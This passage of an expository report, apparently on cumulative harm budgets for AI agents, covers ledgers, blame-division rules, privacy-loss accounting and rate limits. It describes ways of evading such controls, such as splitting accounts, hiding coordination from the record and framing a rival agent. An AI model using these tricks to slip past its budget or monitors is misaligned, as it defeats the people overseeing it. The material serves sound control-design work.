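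The balance therefore has to be stored where copying an agent doesn't duplicate it. In Wang's design, it is held by the governor, which agents can't alter. A parent agent may pass part of its balance to a child, but what it spends plus what it gives away can't exceed what it had. Khan enforces a similar rule with the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that uses a budget after transferring it. This protects a budget only within one program, and software outside it can still spend without permission.

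Delegation is easy to track if everyone involved has a ledger. *Agent libOS* deducts each charge from the agent that acts and from every agent above it in the chain, so an agent can't save budget by handing work to a helper. But an agent might instead ask another company's agent to do the work, or hire a person, and its own ledger would then record only a message. The ledger could treat that message as the risky action and charge for everything the recipient might do as a result. Wang similarly requires the charge for a lasting permission to cover every use and all later effects. If the recipient has no ledger, the charge for the message could easily exceed the whole budget. The alternative is to deal only with agents that have their own ledgers, and to transfer some budget with the task.

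New accounts are harder to deal with, because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's guarantee assumes that the software can verify each account holder's identity. If a customer with a $250,000 budget can open 99 more accounts under other names, the effective budget is $25 million. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The usual defence is to tie each account to something that takes money or effort to duplicate, such as a verified legal identity, a bank account or a deposit. None of these is perfect, since registering another company may cost far less than a second budget is worth.

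Several researchers want agents to carry identifiers for related reasons. Wang cites Tobin South and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that AI agents need authenticated delegation, meaning credentials that let others verify whom an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. For a cumulative budget, the link to the person or company matters most. If each of the 4,000 agents that wrote to the archive had only a unique number, the archive could tell them apart but could not tell that one company ran them all. The same link would make it easier to track what people do through their agents, which would reduce their privacy.

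The archive could also keep the tally itself, and count every email against its 240 minutes no matter who sent it. Opening new accounts would then not increase the total. But somebody with enough accounts could still use up the whole day's allowance, as the colluding agents could with the shared budget.

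## How should a harm be divided among the systems that contributed to it?

A harm has to be divided when several companies have separate budgets and it must count against all of them. If the archive keeps the tally itself, nobody has to divide the total.

Responsibility for a harm can be divided before or after it occurs. The archive could give each of five companies 48 of its 240 minutes a day before anyone writes. Or it could wait until harm occurs and then assign blame using records of who did what. That would be too late to prevent the harm, but the archive could then reduce what each company may do in the next period.

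In both cases, the shares should add up to the whole harm. If they add up to less, the companies can together exceed the cap while their ledgers still show room. If they add up to more, the companies lose room for harmless work. Somebody also has to be able to compute the shares from existing records. A company shouldn't be able to lower its share by splitting its work among several accounts or hiding part of it.

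### Three senders, any two of them enough

Suppose the archive can handle one large batch of letters a week but has to close if it gets two. Three companies each send a batch, and the archive closes, at a cost of £90,000.

One obvious rule is difference-making: each company pays for the harm that happened minus the harm that would have happened without it. Without company A, the archive would still have received two batches and closed, so A pays nothing. The same is true of B and C, so nobody pays for the £90,000. If only two companies had written, neither batch alone would have closed the archive, so each company would have paid the full £90,000, for a total of £180,000.

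To calculate the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, we suppose the companies arrive one at a time. Each pays for the harm its arrival adds, averaged over every possible order. The archive always closes when the second batch arrives, and each company comes second in two of the six orders, so each pays a third, or £30,000. Shapley shares always add up to the total harm.

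Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead measure how close each party came to being decisive. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made that party decisive. If B had held back its batch, A's would have been decisive, so *N* is 1 and A's degree is one half. The three degrees add up to 1.5, which corresponds to £135,000.

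Chockler and Halpern didn't design these degrees as shares, and the total can be far more than the harm when there are barely enough contributions to cause it. If the archive closes at 61 letters and exactly 61 people write, every letter has a degree of 1, so the total is 61 times the harm. If 4,000 people write, the total is only 1.5 percent too high.

They also define blame, which depends on what the agent knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of one tenth. A charge made in advance is more like blame, because it can use only what somebody knew before the action.

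Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare difference-making and the Shapley value with several other rules, including the Banzhaf index, which averages the harm a party adds over all combinations of the others, counting each combination equally. Their own rule, average participation, takes the harm each group of agents could have avoided, divides it equally among the members who matter to the outcome, and averages the results over all groups.

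| Rule | Each company's share | Total for a £90,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-making | 0 | £0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | £90,000 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | £135,000 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | £135,000 |
| Average participation | 4/21 | About £51,000 |

In a simulation with four agents, the result could improve only if at least two of them changed what they did. Difference-making assigned no blame to any agent, the Banzhaf index assigned more total blame than there was harm, and the Shapley value assigned a total equal to the harm.

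### Why no rule has every good property

The Shapley value can penalize an agent for improving, though it looks like the best choice for a ledger. Suppose one agent files the archive's records and another checks them. The filing agent can correct doubtful entries itself or leave them for the checker. The checker is careless, though it could have been careful.

| Filing agent | Errors with the careless checker | Errors with a careful checker |
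|---|---|---|
| Leaves doubtful entries | 10 | 0 |
| Corrects them itself | 8 | 6 |

With two agents, the filing agent's Shapley blame is the average of two numbers. The first is how many errors it could have prevented, given the checker's actual behaviour. The second is how many errors would have remained because of it if the checker had done its best. If the filing agent leaves the entries as they are, the numbers are 2 and 0, so its blame is 1. If it corrects the entries, the numbers are 0 and 6, so its blame is 3. Correcting the entries to adapt to a careless checker therefore reduces the errors from ten to eight but triples the filing agent's blame.

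This problem isn't specific to the Shapley value. Triantafyllou and his co-authors prove that no rule can have all of these properties:

- The shares add up to the whole harm.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
- An agent that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing.
- An agent never gets more blame for a change that improves the joint result while the others act as before.

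Average participation satisfies a weaker form of the last property and never assigns too much blame in total, but it often assigns too little. In the three-company case, it would leave 43 percent of the harm unassigned.

A ledger must have the first property. But the companies could record the whole harm in a shared account without dividing it, and use a rule with better incentives only to decide whose allowance to cut next time.

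The axioms that single out the Shapley value may also not be the right ones. Shapley introduced the value for cooperative games, in *A value for n-person games*. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) finds that for explaining the answers to database queries, only two of the four standard axioms are clearly desirable, and one makes no sense.

The 2021 study proposes a principle called Blackstone consistency, under which an agent never gets more blame because its behaviour is partly unknown. It is named after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In the simulations, rules adjusted to satisfy the principle assigned less total blame as uncertainty grew. This is a good principle for punishment, but charges to a budget should err on the high side when a system's behaviour is uncertain.

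### Splitting, hiding and framing

A company can sometimes reduce its Shapley share by opening another account. Suppose the archive closes at three batches, and A sends two while B and C send one each. A pays two thirds, or £60,000, and the others pay £15,000 each. If A sends its two batches from accounts that look like separate companies, there are four equal senders, who pay £22,500 each. A's total falls to £45,000 for the same letters, and B and C pay the difference.

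*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses a version of the degree of responsibility that stays the same no matter how an agent divides its output among messages. This works because every message carries its author's cryptographic signature. A company could still sign with two names, so this rule also depends on verified identities.

An agent may get a lower degree of responsibility for being more determined to do harm. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of an assassin who poisons a victim's water. If the assassin would not have tried again, the degree is 1. If the assassin would have poisoned the water later anyway, the degree is one half, because preventing the death would have taken two changes. An AI agent that retries every failed action could have its responsibility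 reduced in the same way. The paper fixes this by leaving the agent's own backup actions out when counting the changes.

They also used a card game to test how much the definition of a cause matters. Correcting what they saw as flaws in existing definitions changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50 to 112 percent, depending on the rule.

Hidden coordination is harder to fix. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination between simulated agents off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. Their method didn't shift that responsibility onto the other agents, which is fair to them, but a ledger would be missing part of the harm.

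An agent can also frame a rival. Du and Chen describe an insider that sends a harmful command whenever the rival's message is present and otherwise behaves well. The rival's innocent message is then a cause of the harm. In 600 simulated incidents, attacks of this kind and a related one raised the framed agent's causal responsibility to the maximum every time. If budgets were based on causal responsibility alone, a company could use up a competitor's budget this way.

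Du and Chen protect the victim by finding an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty registered in advance. None of the attacks got past this test. But the 4,000 agents that wrote to the archive broke no duty, so none of them would be found culpable. Du and Chen say that cumulative harms without a threshold event are outside the method's scope.

### Robots that are harmless alone

Assigning blame can also help agents avoid repeating a joint harm. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, apply it to robots that do little or no harm alone but do harm together. For example, one warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor bothers nobody, but several at once block the way for staff.

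Each robot first plans its own task without information about side effects. A central monitor then uses a model of how bad each situation is to calculate a joint penalty *R* for the combined plans. If *R* is above a set tolerance, an algorithm called RECON divides the penalty among the robots.

RECON compares the actual situation with its "counterfactual neighbours", which differ only in features that the robots can change and that affect the penalty. In the corridor, it changes the size of a robot's shelf but not the robot's location. For each robot *i*, it finds *Mᵢ*, the lowest penalty possible if only that robot's features had been different. It then calculates

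*bᵢ* = ½(*R*ₘₐₓ + *ε* + *R* − *Mᵢ*)

where *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible penalty and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Robot *i* gets the share *bᵢ*/(*b*₁ + … + *bₙ*) of the joint penalty, so the shares add up to *R*.

This gives each of the three companies a third. None of them could have kept the archive open alone, so *R* − *Mᵢ* is zero for all three, and *R*ₘₐₓ gives them equal scores. Difference-making would have assigned none of the harm to any of them.

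But *R*ₘₐₓ also gives part of the penalty to robots that couldn't have reduced it. Suppose the joint penalty is 6 and the largest possible penalty is 10. One robot could have reduced the penalty to 2, and the other couldn't have reduced it at all. Their scores are 7 and 5, so they get 3.5 and 2.5 of the penalty. In general, no robot's score can be more than about twice another's. If only two robots in a fleet of 100 could have reduced the penalty, together they would get at most 4 percent of it.

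Penalizing a robot that had no alternative may do little damage in RECON, because the robot will do the same thing whatever the penalty. If the penalty counted against a budget, it would stop innocent robots from working. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, avoids this problem by holding a vehicle responsible only for risk that a safer action would have prevented.

After RECON divides the penalty, the robots plan again, but they reduce the penalty only as far as they can while still completing their tasks optimally. RECON therefore reduces joint harm without enforcing a hard cap on it, and some side effects remained in the simulations even when every robot made a new plan.

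Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated a warehouse, a kitchen where food had to stay away from the rubbish bins, and underwater robots that could damage coral when several carried chemical samples near it. RECON reduced the penalty more than the alternatives did in all three, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, RECON took about 4 minutes for the underwater task, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen.

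They also tried the underwater task with two real wheeled robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. With no correction, the robots were in harmful situations 40 percent of the time. An adapted form of difference-making lowered this only to 39 percent. A version of RECON that also learned to predict penalties in new situations lowered it to 10 percent.

In the simulations, the harm levelled off as more robots joined in, so an eleventh robot in the corridor added almost nothing. These results may not apply to the archive's closure, because there the first batch causes no harm and the second causes all of it.

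### Harm that nobody could have avoided

Rules that hold systems responsible only for avoidable harm have a gap too, because they assign unavoidable harm to no one. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they will crash. If both brake, the first has a 20 percent chance of failing to stop and the second a 60 percent chance, so there is still a 12 percent chance that neither stops and they crash.

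Suppose neither brakes. Mu and Najib apply the Shapley value, assuming that any car left out of a group does its best to avoid a crash. The first car's responsibility is

½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

and the second car's is 0.24 by the same method. The first car gets more because its brakes were more likely to work. Together they account for 0.88 of the crash, and the other 0.12 belongs to neither.

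If both cars brake and still crash, neither is responsible. That seems fair for one crossing, but a fleet that made 100 such crossings would have 12 crashes on average, and the cars' ledgers would record none of them. The unavoidable risk should count against the budget of whoever decided to send the cars out in the snow.

### What nobody can observe

All these rules except equal division require some knowledge of what would have happened otherwise. For software, an investigator can sometimes find out by running it again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that repeats an agent's run with one step resampled, then measures how the outcomes change. The replays are exact only if the model and its software are fixed and deterministic. For models that a company hosts remotely, the result is a statistical estimate.

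The number of combinations also grows quickly. In Du and Chen's tests, the computing work doubled with each additional candidate cause, so they could handle at most about eight candidates in a second. Identical copies are easier because equal contributors get equal shares, but this shortcut doesn't work for a mixed fleet.

Asking a language model who was to blame is easier but unreliable. Du and Chen gave language models simulated accidents that nobody had caused. The models blamed somebody every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

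Rival companies are unlikely to let each other rerun their systems. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that investigators can identify the responsible parties without full records, but need full records to divide responsibility according to what each party caused. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of events, and some outcomes have no single point of failure.

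One way to avoid dividing a harm among systems is to count it against the group as a whole. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to corporate law, which holds a firm liable as one entity instead of dividing liability among its employees. A group of companies could likewise share one budget and settle the division among themselves by contract.

People's choices often contribute to a harm, but people can't be rerun. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant who together failed to treat a patient with sepsis. If the clinician had overridden one of the AI's recommendations, the treatment would have had an estimated 82 percent chance of success. About 46 percent of the override's effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54 percent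 from changes in the patient's condition.

Even these figures depend on assumptions, because several causal models can fit the same observations perfectly and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which model is right. Human judgment may also be biased. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same action. A ledger based on such judgments would assign AI systems too small a share of the harm.

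Delay makes harm harder to divide. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that an agent's action often affects the outcome through other agents' later responses. By the time the harm appears, the budget period may be over and the agent gone. The ledger could hold back part of each budget until late effects have had time to appear, but someone would have to guess how long that takes.

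### Charging by activity

A much simpler method is to charge for activity, such as letters sent or files changed. It needs no replays, and a company gains nothing by splitting its accounts. When A sends two of the four batches, it is charged half of the £90,000 whether it uses one account or two. If every action adds the same amount of harm, whatever other actions are taken, activity charges match the Shapley value.

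Dividing a harm equally among actions works badly when the actions differ. If one agent reads 9,999 records and another deletes the only backup, this method assigns the first agent 99.99 percent of the loss. It also gives companies a reason to pack more into each action. An agent that fails to stop a harm gets no share, because it took no action. Du and Chen studied a team of language models solving mathematics problems and found that at least 95 percent of the failures were caused by both a model that made a mistake and another that should have caught it.

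The archive could set a different charge for each kind of activity, based on the average staff time it takes, and add a separate charge for required checks that an agent skips. These charges would be less accurate than a full causal analysis of each case, but the archive could compute them before the letters go out. It would have to revise them regularly, because companies would favour activities whose charges were too low.

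## What does accounting for privacy loss show about cumulative limits?

If the archive charges by activity, it has to estimate each charge. In differential privacy, researchers can prove that the charges are high enough. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a way to publish statistics about a group while limiting what the statistics reveal about any one member.

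Privacy loss accounting addresses the problem that answers which are harmless separately can reveal private information when combined. Suppose a small firm publishes its average salary every month. In May, nine people earn an average of £30,000. In June a tenth person joins, nobody else's pay changes, and the average is £32,000. Neither figure alone reveals anyone's salary. But the ten salaries total £320,000 and the first nine total £270,000, so the newcomer earns £50,000.

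Under differential privacy, whoever holds the data adds random noise to every answer. If the answer is a count of how many people in a town have diabetes, noise with an average size of ten barely affects a total in the thousands, but it hides whether any particular person is in that total. However, someone who asks the same question 100 times, with fresh noise each time, can average the answers and reduce the error to about one. The data holder therefore needs a budget for all the answers together.

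### What the budget measures

The unit is ε (epsilon). Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the standard definition. Let *x* and *x*′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be a program that gives noisy answers. For every set *S* of possible answers, and with either database as *x*, it must be true that

P[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × P[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

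One person's record can make any result at most exp(ε) times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ (delta) for rare, worse leaks.

A count with noise of average size ten has an ε of 0.1, so one record can make a result at most 10.5 percent more likely. Suppose an insurer knows everybody's health except Anna's and thinks there is an even chance that she has diabetes. Seeing one such count can raise the insurer's estimate to at most 52.5 percent. A count with an ε of 1 could raise it to 73 percent, and one with an ε of 10 to 99.995 percent.

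This limit holds whatever the insurer already knows. The accounting measures exposure rather than harm. It ignores the consequences of disclosure, as the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) points out, so a question about diabetes uses as much of the privacy budget as one about hair colour.

### Adding up many answers

If two answers can each make a result exp(0.1) times as likely, together they can make it exp(0.2) times as likely. The epsilons for answers about the same person therefore add up, as do the deltas. This is called sequential composition. If each answer has an epsilon of 0.1, 100 answers have a total epsilon of at most 10, which in the worst case would leave the insurer almost certain about Anna.

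Parallel composition applies to questions about separate people. If the data holder publishes one count for each of 50 towns, and each person lives in only one town, each record affects only one answer. The total loss is then 0.1, the same as for a single count, rather than 5. That figure suits a promise to each person, but it would be the same for one town or 5,000. Privacy accounting doesn't limit the sum across people, which is what matters when a chatbot slightly shifts millions of opinions.

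Simple addition assumes that every answer leaks as much as it can, always in the same direction. In fact, the noise makes some answers point towards Anna having diabetes and others away from it, and these partly cancel. Advanced composition uses this to prove a lower total. For *k* answers that each cost ε, the total is at most

*k*ε(exp(ε) − 1) + ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ))

where δ is now a slack that the data holder chooses, roughly the chance that the loss is higher. For 100 answers at 0.1 and a slack of one in a million, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 5.26, so the total is about 6.3 instead of 10.

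| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |

With only a few answers, simple addition gives the lower figure, and the data holder can use whichever is lower.

A ledger for harm usually can't save budget this way, because one minute of staff time doesn't cancel another. The saving also depends on noise that is independent for each answer and that keeps the average leak to at most about ε²/2 when no answer can leak more than ε. By contrast, a limit of ten minutes per email doesn't force the average below ten, and copies of one model may all fail together.

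### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In the standard theorems, an analyst can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but must fix the number of questions and the ε of each in advance. An agent is unlikely to work like that. It might stop early, or ask a more precise question because the last answer looked promising.

Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for this case. A privacy filter halts the session before the loss exceeds a total set in advance. A privacy odometer keeps a running upper bound on the loss so far and needs no preset total.

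With simple addition, an odometer and a filter can both add up the epsilons actually used without loosening the bound. The advanced formula is harder to apply because the privacy loss drifts up and down as answers come in. An analyst can keep asking until the noise happens to have revealed unusually much, and then stop, but the formula only allows for bad luck at a moment fixed in advance. Rogers and colleagues proved that an odometer therefore sometimes has to show a slightly higher figure, though the difference disappears at the very small values of δ that people normally use. A filter can avoid this increase because its guarantee has to hold for only one total.

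The first filters were too loose to be practical. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, found a much tighter one, which halts the session before

√(2 ln(1/δ) × *V*) + *V*/2

would exceed the budget, where *V* is the sum of the squares of the epsilons, including the next one. For 100 answers at 0.1, this comes to about 5.8. That is below the 6.3 from the older formula, even though the analyst was free to change plans after every answer.

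Privacy filters are the closest match to a budget for an adaptive agent, because the proof covers every strategy the agent could use. Wang's governor is similar and totals its charges by simple addition, but those charges can be too low for the actions that agents select. Privacy filters avoid this problem because the ε for each question already covers the worst case, so an analyst gains nothing by picking the most revealing questions.

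### Privacy budgets in use

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau (2021) set a privacy-loss budget of ε = 19.61 for the data that states use to redraw voting districts, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for housing. A trial version in April 2021 had used 12.2, but users wanted more accurate figures for small places, tribal areas, and race and ethnicity. One record can make a result up to about 200,000 times as likely at 12.2, and up to about 330 million times as likely at 19.61. That worst-case bound is hardly a limit, though a real attacker would probably learn much less than it allows.

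Other publications used more of the budget. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) described a plan for many releases to draw on one global total, which a committee would divide among them. The cap was a compromise between accuracy and privacy, and more people made requests for accuracy than for privacy. But the Bureau refused some requests, such as those for nearly perfect figures for single blocks.

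The privacy loss counted against a budget can be an overestimate. The Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024) reports that, a year after one release was published, better mathematics halved its calculated privacy loss from 19.776 to 9.888 (on a different scale, called rho), with no change to the published data. The overestimate was safe, but the Bureau could have published more accurate figures within the same budget.

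The Bureau may no longer use this method for products covered by the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect in June 2026. The order bans added noise, so the Bureau must coarsen figures or withhold them, as the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) explains. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blames the order for indefinitely delaying new American Community Survey results. Coarsening figures doesn't by itself stop leaks from adding up, since the firm's average salaries were also coarse and two of them were enough to reveal the newcomer's pay.

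Apple used differential privacy to collect data from people's own devices. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) examined the code and settings to see how Apple's privacy budget worked. Each item, such as an emoji or a new word, added a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, but the software permitted a loss of up to 16 a day across four uses. Unused budget rolled over and there was no lifetime cap, so the permitted loss after a year was 5,840. One of the four uses was not yet active on Macs, so the actual maximum was 6 a day. Apple also received no user identifiers with the data, and Tang and colleagues left open how much that helped.

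When many projects need the same data, somebody has to decide which of them get the privacy budget. Luo (2021), in *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, describes PrivateKube, software that manages privacy in a data centre alongside resources such as processor time. Unlike processor time, privacy budget can't be reused when a job ends. *DPack* (2022) presents a scheduler designed to fit in as many jobs as possible. It uses an approximation because finding the best selection is too slow in general. On a workload based on Alibaba's machine-learning cluster, it scheduled 1.3 to 1.7 times as many jobs as a scheduler designed for fairness, but it was less fair. A company whose harm budget can't cover every proposed action would face the same choice.

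### Agents that read private data

An agent can query private data many times in one session. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, describes accounting for privacy loss over the whole session as an open problem.

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) proposes a limit on private calls for agents that write new prompts for themselves from a user's private history. The designer sets the limit in advance, and the agent stops when it reaches it. Retries and calls that return nothing also count. The agent can decide whether to stop or retry based only on the number of calls and on outputs that already contain noise, because a decision based on the raw data would leak information without being counted as privacy loss. In one example, the agent writes four prompts with up to eight calls each, and each call adds 0.025 to the privacy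 loss, for at most 0.8. Choosing among the prompts adds 0.3 and two later reads of the agent's memory add 0.5, for a total of at most 1.6.

A tight total privacy budget makes an agent less accurate, but how much less depends heavily on how it adds noise. In tests in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), lowering the average total budget from about 31 to 1.25 raised the rate of wrong risk classifications from 0.6 to 10.2 percent with one method, but only from 0.3 to 2.2 percent with the best method.

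Some budgets for agents also cap a running total, but without the mathematics of privacy loss accounting. In *PlanTwin* (2026), a model in the cloud plans tasks without seeing the user's raw data. Each time a local gatekeeper discloses a detail about an object, it adds a set amount to that object's total, which it keeps below a threshold. Across 60 tasks, agents used about 60 percent of the budget on average, and no object exceeded its limit. But the amounts, such as 0.5 for disclosing what kind of object something is, are assigned rather than calculated from a measure of privacy loss, so staying under the cap doesn't show how much the cloud model can infer.

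### What most other harms lack

Privacy budgets can be proven to hold because researchers agree on how to define privacy loss, the loss from each answer has a worst-case limit, and a gatekeeper sees every query. Most harms from AI activity have neither an agreed definition nor a worst-case limit. A single company can more easily set up a gatekeeper for its own agents, but nobody sees every action when the agents belong to many companies.

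The worst-case limit is probably the hardest part to provide. A company can decide to measure harm in dollars and send every action through one ledger, but it can't shrink an action's effects by adding noise. The charges in the irreversibility budget, for example, are only estimates.

Sometimes a designer can create a limit. The archive could stop work on every enquiry after ten minutes, so that no email could take more staff time than the amount counted against the budget. A company could count the full price of each purchase against its budget, since it can't lose more than that on the purchase itself, but the budget would then cover fewer orders.

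The privacy loss from an answer also needs to be counted only once. Under a theorem that Rogers and colleagues restate, nothing anyone does later with the answer can increase that loss, unless they query the data again. An email or a piece of software, by contrast, can do further harm months later, so any amount counted against an impact budget in advance would have to include that harm.

Even with differential privacy, giving each analyst a separate budget lets the total privacy loss grow with the number of analysts. Suppose ten analysts each have a budget of 1 for the database that contains Anna's record. If they pool or publish their answers, her privacy loss can reach 10 although nobody exceeded a budget. The data holder can prevent this by setting one budget for the database and counting every query against it, no matter who asks.

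That works for one database. But if a hospital and a pharmacy both hold Anna's records, and each answers questions within a privacy budget of 1, her total loss can reach 2, and neither can see how much of that loss the other has caused.

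## Should the limit apply to a running total or to a rate?

The archive's limit of 240 minutes resets every morning because the staff have more time to give each day. A limit on privacy loss can't safely reset, because nobody can take back answers that are already public. The first case calls for a rate limit, which caps the amount added per unit of time, such as emails per day. The second calls for a stock limit, which caps the amount that has accumulated, such as emails waiting for a reply.

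The choice depends mostly on how quickly the harm goes away. Let *S* be the accumulated harm, and suppose that it grows by *r* units a day while a fraction *d* of it fades each day. Its daily change is then

*r* − *dS*

Growth and fading balance when *dS* equals *r*, so the harm settles at *r*/*d*.

Suppose serious trouble begins at 100 units, and half of any harm fades within 30 days. Then *d* is about 2.3 percent, and agents can add about 2.3 units a day indefinitely without taking the total past 100. If the harm never fades, adding 2.3 units a day takes the total past 100 in about 43 days. Halving the rate postpones this to about day 87, and any constant rate above zero eventually passes the limit.

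| Half of the harm fades in | Highest steady rate that keeps the total under 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 9.9 a day |
| 30 days | 2.3 a day |
| 1 year | 1.3 a week |
| 10 years | 6.9 a year |
| Never | None |

Rate limits therefore suit harms that fade, such as server load or demands on people's attention. They are also easy to run, because the software only has to count recent actions. Stock limits suit harms that last, such as disclosed secrets, deleted records and lost species.

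*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for at a cost, and those it cannot remedy. For actions with no remedy, *d* is zero unless the harm fades on its own.

If *d* is wrong, far more harm can accumulate than expected. If the half-life is really 300 days instead of 30, harm added at 2.3 units a day passes 100 units on about day 46, almost as soon as if nothing faded, and eventually levels off at 1,000. Checking the daily rate won't reveal the error, so somebody has to measure the accumulated harm from time to time.

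An organization can sometimes recover its ability to bear a harm even when the harm itself is permanent. For example, a company doesn't get back the money it loses on a bad purchase, but it earns more. This recovery is the best justification for the renewable windows in Mohammadi's irreversibility budget.

One action can also need both kinds of limit. When an AI company's crawler copies a web page, the load on the server lasts only a moment, but the company may keep the copy for years. A limit on requests per minute protects the server, but a slow crawler can still copy the whole site. Visits from AI crawlers are now very common. Cloudflare's chief executive said that automated systems, including every kind of bot, made 57.5 percent of requests for web content in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13%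 of all web traffic*, cites data from the company 51Degrees in which visits from AI harvesting bots rose by more than 60 percent in a year.

### Reports sent to open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and let strangers send in bug reports and changes, which a small group of maintainers must read. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the open-source file-transfer tool curl, reports in his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the project receives an average of more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, the Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau says that reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day.

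Many of the earlier reports were worthless. More than 15 percent of submissions to curl's reward programme used to describe real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5 percent did (Chiang 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). By April 2026, curl had stopped getting worthless reports and was getting more and more good ones, almost all written with AI (Zorz 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Good reports take a lot of work to handle, since the team has to check each claim, write a fix and explain the flaw to the public, so the overload now comes largely from reports that no sensible rule would forbid.

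The model assumes that a fixed fraction of the harm clears each day, but maintainers clear a roughly fixed number of reports. If they can clear ten a day, the backlog stays level when ten arrive, but when eleven arrive it grows by one every day and never levels off. A safe rate limit therefore can't be even slightly above what the maintainers can handle.

Some bug reports never leave the backlog. Parts of QEMU, a program that imitates other computers, have few active maintainers. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues concern those parts, and Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, thinks nobody is likely to look at those issues. Reports about those parts therefore accumulate even when new ones arrive slowly.

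GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, now uses both kinds of limit. Since October 2026 it has capped how many private vulnerability reports one account can file in a day, both to a single project and across the site. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, notes that GitHub hasn't published the exact caps. Anyone who reaches a cap has to wait to file more, but can still comment on earlier reports. A project can also set a daily limit on the reports it receives from all accounts combined, and exempt people it trusts.

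GitHub has a stock limit for pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Chiang explains that since June 2026 a project has been able to cap how many an outsider may have open at once, and closing or merging one makes room for another. The rate at which an outsider can send requests therefore depends on how fast the maintainers handle them. If the cap is three and the maintainers take three days over each request, the outsider can send about one a day. If the maintainers all go on holiday, the outsider soon has to stop, whereas under a daily limit the requests would keep coming.

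A bad pull request usually burdens maintainers only briefly. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) found that maintainers typically close pull requests they consider AI slop within three days. The number of these pull requests rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026.

Senders can reduce the load too. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

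### Bursts and resets

A daily limit still lets somebody use the whole day's allowance at once. One account sent QEMU 120 plausible reports within a few minutes.

Fixed windows make bursts worse. Suppose a service allows 100 requests a day and resets its count at midnight. A program can send 100 requests at 11:59 p.m. and another 100 at 12:01 a.m., which makes 200 in two minutes. Many online services count this way. The example response in GitHub's *Deprecation notice* (2026) gives a program its limit of 5,000 requests, the number remaining and the exact time of the next reset.

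A sliding window, which always counts the previous 24 hours, closes this gap but still allows 100 requests in one minute. Computer networks often use a token bucket instead. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a day, and each action takes one token. When the bucket is empty, the next action has to wait for a new token, or the system refuses it. A full bucket therefore allows a burst of *b* actions, followed by a steady flow of *r* a day. Over *T* days, the total is at most

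*b* + *rT*

| Limit | Most in two minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most in any 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a day, reset at midnight | 200 | 200 | 3,100 |
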